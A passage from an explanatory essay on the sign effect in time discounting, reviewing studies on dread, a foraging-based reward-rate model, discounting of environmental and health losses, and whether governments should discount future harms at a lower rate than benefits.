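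Another of these studies tested whether the difference was just loss aversion. The researchers selected pairs of one good and one bad event that participants were unsure whether to accept together, which suggests the two were about equally strong. The average ratings for anticipation were still 24 for the good events and −57 for the bad ones.

These ratings are good evidence of an asymmetry but weaker evidence that it causes the sign effect. Someone who wants a prize immediately will naturally say that she dislikes waiting for it, so a low rating for anticipating a gain may be another measure of her impatience. The ratings for losses have less of this problem.

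Sun, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Waiting is painful*, tried to change people's dread directly. Students imagined having a tooth out without anaesthetic in five days and copied out two passages, one about sleepless days of worry and the other about enjoying the remaining time. Those who started with the passage about worry expected a more unpleasant wait. They also leaned more towards having five other bad events happen now instead of next week. The difference was significant for three of these events, including losing ¥100.

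The experiment is suggestive, but the second passage also mentioned that the doctor might cancel the extraction. The passage may therefore have given people a practical reason to delay bad events, as well as reducing their dread. The experiment also didn't compare losses with gains, so it shows at most that dread makes people want losses sooner.

In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues asked 259 students when in the coming year they would like to lose a sum of money, and why. For ¥10, 46% wanted to lose it immediately, compared with 11% for ¥10,000. Dread made up 40% of the reasons given for the smallest sum and 20% for the largest, while lack of money rose from 17% to 40%. These results support Hardisty's finding about magnitude and add a practical reason for it, since people can cover a small loss today but may need time to pay a large one. In 1996, however, Gretchen Chapman found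 the usual magnitude effect for losses.

### Different kinds of loss

If dread drives the sign effect, people should be most eager to get the losses they dread most over with, unless the consequences are lasting. The evidence partly fits this prediction. When Sun and colleagues asked people to choose between having a loss now or later, an average of 64% chose now for a hornet sting, embarrassment, rejection or a poor performance. For losing ¥100, 55% chose now, which was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. In Hardisty's ratings, people dreaded having a leg amputated more than any other event but strongly preferred to postpone it, as Loewenstein's model implies. They dreaded a painful dental procedure almost as much and leaned towards having it immediately.

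Christine Harris (2012) found that people would also rather lose a good friend or an irreplaceable photograph now than later, according to Sun and colleagues. Those losses are lasting, so they do not fit Loewenstein's rule. Hardisty describes two other difficulties that Harris's results raise. People chose the sooner of two losses if it was immediate, but the later one if both were in the future. Constant dread cannot explain that switch for losses of the same size, though the switch makes sense if people especially value not having to wait at all. Harris also found that ratings of dread did not predict people's choices about electric shocks.

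Dread is hardest to use as an explanation when the losses are monetary, yet researchers have mostly studied the sign effect with money. Loewenstein's respondents discounted losses of $4 and $1,000 in the ordinary way. Sun and colleagues suspect that this was due to his method, because asking people to name a price leads them to value a loss in monetary terms and so to discount it as usual. The clearest behavioural evidence for dread comes from pain. In a 2006 experiment by Berns and colleagues, some people chose a stronger electric shock now over a weaker one later. *Why wait?* reports that neural responses rose more steeply during the wait in people who chose larger shocks sooner.

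In *Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences*, Dawson and Johnson (2026) use economic survey data to estimate that people feel more displeasure when anticipating losses than pleasure when anticipating equal gains. According to PsyPost's *the psychology behind why we pay to avoid uncertainty*, people who felt more dread were also less willing to wait for rewards, perhaps because waiting for an uncertain outcome prolongs their anxiety. That would widen the sign effect by raising the discount rate for gains. However, the survey measures emotion indirectly, and Dawson and Johnson describe their evidence for the link between risk avoidance and impatience as suggestive.

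If anticipation causes the sign effect, the effect should also be weaker for past events, since nobody can dread something that has already happened. *The sign effect in past and future discounting* (Molouki, Hardisty and Caruso, 2019) compared past and future events. Sun and colleagues cite it as direct evidence that dread affects time preferences.

### What else the time could bring

A third explanation is that waiting takes time that an animal or a person could otherwise use to obtain other rewards. Losing that time makes a delayed gain less attractive and a delayed loss worse. This explanation doesn't require dread or a special value function.

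Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2014), in *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, propose that animals and humans try to maximise their average rate of reward over a window that runs from the recent past to the arrival of the next outcome. Let T be the length of the past they take into account, and a their average reward per unit of time during it. An immediate amount V gives an average of (aT + V)/T over the window. An outcome r after a delay t gives (aT + r)/(T + t). Setting the two equal and solving for V gives the present value of the delayed outcome:

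V = (r − a · t) / (1 + t/T)

The term a · t is what the person would normally earn during the wait. The formula subtracts it whether r is positive or negative, so it brings a gain closer to zero and pushes a loss further from it. Suppose the delay is 10 days and T is 40 days.

| Background reward | Present value of a $100 gain | Present value of a $100 loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 a day | $64 | −$96 |
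| Nothing | $80 | −$80 |
| −$2 a day | $96 | −$64 |

The sign effect should therefore disappear when the background rate is zero and reverse when it is negative, that is, when life has recently brought more losses than gains. The other two explanations do not predict this.

The formula also fits the puzzling results for small losses. With a background reward of $2 a day, a $10 loss in ten days has a present value of −$24, so it is far better to take the loss now. A $10,000 loss in ten days keeps only about 80% of its weight, so it is better to wait. Waiting is better when the loss is larger than aT, the total reward over the remembered past, which is $80 here. For gains, the formula gives the ordinary magnitude effect, because a · t is a larger share of a small reward than of a large one.

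The main objection to Namboodiri and colleagues' theory is that waiting for money rarely prevents anyone from earning more. They assume that no other rewards are available during the wait, and an animal that waits for one source of food may indeed have to give up others. But someone who agrees to receive $500 next year can keep working in the meantime. The theory applies to such choices only if people use a rule suited to foraging even when its main assumption is false.

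In one simulated task, a version of the rule with unlimited memory earned more than ten times as much as the standard discounting rules. This shows that the rule can work well, but not that people follow it. None of the sign-effect experiments described so far varied the background rate of reward, so they didn't test the theory's most distinctive prediction. An experiment could test it by giving people a steady stream of small gains or small losses while they choose between delayed outcomes that they really have to wait for.

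## What does the effect mean for valuing distant risks?

A harm of $1 million in 50 years is worth about $372,000 today at a discount rate of 2%, and about $54,000 at 6%. At the lower rate, a government can justify spending almost seven times as much now to prevent it. People discount future losses less than future gains. This would support using a lower rate for public harms than for public benefits only if the sign effect applied to the harms governments deal with, not only to fines and fees, and if governments had a reason to copy it.

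### Clean air and illness

Hardisty and Weber, in *Discounting Future Green* (2009), compared how people discount money, environmental outcomes and health in three studies, all with hypothetical outcomes. In one scenario, a local government planned a temporary change to its emissions rules. The air would be better or worse for 21 days starting now, or for a different number of days starting in a year. In other scenarios, rubbish piled up during a strike, or the participant fell ill for 12 weeks.

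The analysis covered 65 people in the first study and 118 in the second, who came from the ten American postcodes with the worst air. The table gives average discount rates for a one-year delay.

| Study | Outcome | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Money | 35% | 6% |
| | Air quality | 45% | 8% |
| | Better public transport (gain), uncollected rubbish (loss) | 49% | 9% |
| Second | Money | 58% | 7% |
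| | Air quality | 45% | 13% |
| | Health | 77% | −1% |

Whether an outcome was a gain or a loss affected discounting more than whether it involved money, air quality or health. In the second study, discount rates for gains and losses differed by 32 to 78 percentage points, while the rates for the three kinds of loss were within 14 points of each other. Participants discounted health losses least. On average, they considered 12 weeks of illness now about as bad as 11.9 weeks of illness in a year, and 43% had a discount rate of zero or below.

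The third study, with 146 people, added a ten-year delay and spread the money over time, at $9 a day for 28 days. Participants again discounted gains more than losses at both delays. On average, they considered 28 days of worse air starting now as bad as 34 days starting in a year or 58 days starting in ten years. Those answers imply yearly discount rates of 21% for the one-year delay and 7.6% for the ten-year delay, so the rate for environmental losses also falls as the delay grows.

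These results cast doubt on the idea that people treat the environment as a special case. Gattig and Hendrickx (2007) concluded from a review that 30% to 50% of people do not discount environmental risks. But as Hardisty and Weber point out, none of the studies in that review compared environmental with monetary outcomes directly or controlled for sign. In their first two studies, between 25% and 35% of people had a discount rate of zero or below for environmental losses, and 28% or 29% did for monetary losses. This suggests that people's refusal to discount has more to do with the outcome being a loss than with it being environmental.

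### Fifty years and two countries

*How to measure time preferences* compared methods in a study of 516 people, with delays of up to 50 years. It analysed the 316 who passed an attention check, and summarised each person's answers with the discount function φ(t) = 1/(1 + kt), in which the yearly rate falls over time. The median k was 0.75 for gains and 0.15 for losses when people filled in blanks, 1.59 and 0.15 with lists of choices, and 2.55 and 0.29 with a series of choices that adapted to earlier answers.

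Based on the figures from the fill-in-the-blank questions, $1 million in 50 years is worth about $26,000 today as a gain and $118,000 as a loss. But Hardisty also fitted a constant rate to the same answers, and the median for losses was 8% with continuous compounding. At that rate, the loss is worth only $18,000, so the choice of discount function changes the result more than the sign does.

The same participants answered questions about air quality, but the published article set those results aside as inconclusive. In the fill-in-the-blank version, 38% of people valued a change in air quality in 50 years more than the same change now. Only 7% and 11% did so in the two choice versions, and Hardisty concludes that most of the 38% were confused. The evidence for a sign effect at 50 years is therefore only about money.

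In *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses* (2014), Gong, Krantz and Weber compared 107 Americans with 77 Chinese people living in China and 110 living abroad. Their scenarios involved money, air quality, fish stocks and old trees, all with a one-year delay. Both Chinese groups discounted gains more than the Americans did, but all three groups discounted losses at similar rates.

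Participants' comments suggest why. Of the 13 people in China who commented on monetary gains, five mentioned inflation, while none of the 20 Americans did. Several also distrusted the lottery that was supposed to pay them. For losses, people in both countries thought more about the amount and the burden of owing something. The sign effect can therefore be larger in one country than in another even if people in both give future harms the same weight. A government deciding how much weight to give a future harm can learn more from the discount rate for losses than from the gap between the rates for gains and losses.

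### Rare, shared and very distant harms

Most of these losses were certain, modest and temporary, and respondents imagined suffering them personally. Even in the air-quality scenarios, Hardisty and Weber told people to consider only their own preference. They designed the environmental scenarios to match the monetary ones, which made the comparison fairer but the scenarios less like real environmental problems. A flood or epidemic decades away may never happen, would mostly harm other people and could do permanent damage. People tend to postpone lasting harms, so a discount rate near zero for a 12-week illness gives little reason to expect the same rate for permanent disability.

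The uncertainty of distant harms may even reverse the sign effect. In *Gain/Loss Asymmetry in Risky Intertemporal Choice*, Shelley (1991) asked 30 MBA students to rate 128 investments. Each offered a 40% or 60% chance of a gain of up to $1,000, and otherwise a loss of up to $900, immediately or after up to two years. Students could invest real money in a scaled-down version of one of them. Shelley used the ratings to estimate how steeply they discounted delayed gains and losses.

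| Delay | Gain | Loss | Loss, after allowing for general doubt about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.9% | 22.3% | 14.9% |
| 1 year | 6.0% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| 2 years | 3.9% | 7.3% | 5.6% |

Losses were discounted about twice as fast as gains. The last column comes from a model that applies a one-off reduction to any delayed outcome because the future is uncertain. This reduction explained much of the difference and was significant only for losses. One explanation is that people expect to use the time before a loss to avoid or reduce it. Results also varied between individuals, and only seven of the 30 students consistently discounted losses faster. Shelley warns against applying the result to deaths, disease or environmental decay. A 40% chance of losing money is also very different from a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

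Uncertainty can also lower the discount rate for losses, as Gong and colleagues point out. Cautious people who don't know how rich they will be have more reason to pay now, while they can afford it.

Doubts about whether a loss will happen create a risk of double counting. Analysts normally multiply a possible harm by its probability before discounting it, so a 10% chance of losing $1 million counts as $100,000. If they then use a discount rate estimated from people who doubted that a future loss would happen, they reduce the harm twice for the same uncertainty.

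Dread is also a poor basis for a low discount rate on very distant risks. Dread matters only if someone knows about the risk and worries about it during the wait, and people who are not yet born can do neither. A parent may worry now about a flood that will harm her grandchildren, but her worry is a present harm, which analysts can count separately. If they lowered the discount rate on the flood damage instead, the allowance for worry would depend on the value of the buildings rather than on how many people were worried.

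### The baseline decides the answer

Suppose a government discounts harms at 2% and benefits at 6%, and a $200,000 sea wall would prevent $1 million of flood damage in 50 years. If the government compares the flood with the town as it is today, the damage is a loss. Preventing it is worth $372,000 today, so the government builds the wall. If it instead starts from the forecast, in which the town floods, the same protection counts as a gain worth $54,000 today, and the government does not build the wall.

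Dietz and Venmans (2016), in *Losing the environment*, use an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues to illustrate how much a reference point can matter. People who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $5.79 to sell it, more than twice what other people would pay for one. In Dietz and Venmans's model, the reference point for environmental quality is an average of past levels, weighted toward recent ones.

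A government could adopt such a rule, but the baseline would move over time. After decades of worsening air, people would be used to dirty air, and cleaning it would count as a gain. The case for repairing the damage would therefore weaken the longer it lasted. A legal right to clean air would fix the baseline, but the value of clean air would then depend on whether the law granted that right.

Separate rates can also lead to absurd results when the baseline is not in dispute. Imagine a project that costs nothing today but in 50 years brings a benefit of $1 million and requires a $200,000 clean-up. It leaves people $800,000 better off. But the benefit is worth $54,000 today at 6% and the clean-up costs $74,000 at 2%, so the government rejects the project. It could avoid this by subtracting the cost from the benefit before discounting, but then the result would depend on which costs and benefits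 it treated as one project.

### Choosing for other people

Most of the studies so far asked people about their own gains and losses. Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, instead asked 363 students to imagine working for an environmental agency. In one task, a company wanted to close part of a forest to the public, either now or in 20 years, and the students chose between closures of different sizes. In the gain version, the company would reopen part of a forest. Other tasks involved air pollution and soil fertility.

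This design separates two reasons for discounting. Pure time preference, δ, means caring less about an outcome only because it is later. Inequality aversion, η, measures how much less an improvement counts when it goes to people who already have more. If environmental quality grows at a rate g, the discount rate for it is

r = δ + η · g

Pure time preference was about 0.4% a year for losses and 1.1% for gains, while inequality aversion was 0.13 higher for losses. The table shows the resulting total discount rates.

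| Environmental quality over 20 years | Rate for gains | Rate for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Improves by 2% a year | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Stays the same | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Worsens by 2% a year | −2.9% | −3.8% |

Higher inequality aversion partly offsets the sign effect when the environment is improving, and adds to it when the environment is getting worse. But the sign changes the discount rate by at most one percentage point, while going from an improving to a worsening environment changes it by about seven. For a distant environmental harm, a good forecast of the state of the environment therefore matters much more than a separate rate for losses.

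The estimate for inequality aversion is also less certain than the one for time preference. In a more detailed analysis, inequality aversion was clearly higher for losses only when the environment was improving, and it was lower for losses when the inequality was between two regions today. Venmans and Groom discarded about 27% of the indifference points as inconsistent.

Loss aversion is not a general reason to use a lower rate either. In Dietz and Venmans' model, well-being depends on both environmental quality and how it compares with what people are used to. Their main result is that loss aversion mostly raises the environmental discount rate when environmental quality is falling.

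The reason is that an improvement has two effects in the model. It reduces today's loss, which is worth more to a loss-averse person. But it also gets people used to a better environment, which makes later losses feel larger. When quality falls steadily, the effects combine into a factor θ, which multiplies the growth term in the discount rate:

θ = 1 / (1 + [δ/(α + δ)] · h′/v′)

Here α is the speed at which people get used to change, h′ is the value of avoiding a small loss relative to the reference point, and v′ is the ordinary value of a small improvement in environmental quality. Suppose δ is 1%, α is 3% and h′ equals v′, so θ is 0.8. If quality is falling by 2% a year and η is 2, the discount rate is −3% without loss aversion. With loss aversion, the growth term shrinks from −4% to −3.2%, and the rate rises to −2.2%. Loss aversion makes environmental decline worse overall, but in this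 case it shifts weight from later improvements to earlier ones.

### Should governments follow the preference?

One argument for discounting harms at a lower rate is that public decisions should reflect what the public wants. Venmans and Groom cite the view that experts' principles for discounting are acceptable only if the public can endorse them. They connect this view with John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two agree. They also give the usual reply that majority support does not make a view of justice correct.

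The argument is right that a government should not ignore what people value, but most of the evidence concerns people's preferences about their own lives. A woman who would rather be ill now than next year has not expressed a view about how much a stranger's illness matters in 50 years. The students who chose for others are better evidence, and they showed only a small sign effect. Reflective equilibrium also requires people to reconsider their judgements. Researchers could describe the same sea wall first as a gain and then as an avoided loss, and ask people whether they still wanted to value it differently under the two descriptions. None of the studies described here did so.

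The opposing argument is that a time preference that depends on sign is arbitrary, and so irrational. A pain or pleasure is just as intense if it comes later. Someone with a pure time preference of 5% for pleasures and 1% for pains cannot explain why time should matter more for pleasures.

The sign effect alone doesn't show that ordinary people are irrational, because much of it may not be pure time preference. Someone who would lose sleep over a debt has a good reason to pay it early, and people generally don't regard the pattern as a mistake when researchers point it out. Even an arbitrary preference isn't always irrational, since nobody needs a reason to prefer one flavour of ice cream to another.

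If a later date does not make an outcome matter less, any positive pure time preference is also arbitrary, even one that is the same for gains and losses. Supporters of the argument may not want to go that far. Gong and colleagues note that Nicholas Stern defended the low discount rate of 1.4% in his 2006 review of climate economics by arguing that positive pure time preference is unethical in public policy. His position removes pure time preference from gains and losses alike, apart from a small allowance for the chance that humanity dies out.

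The objection is more convincing against governments. A person may have unexplained preferences about her own life, but a government that gives someone else's future less weight owes that person a reason. The sign of the outcome cannot be that reason, because the government can change it by choosing a different baseline.
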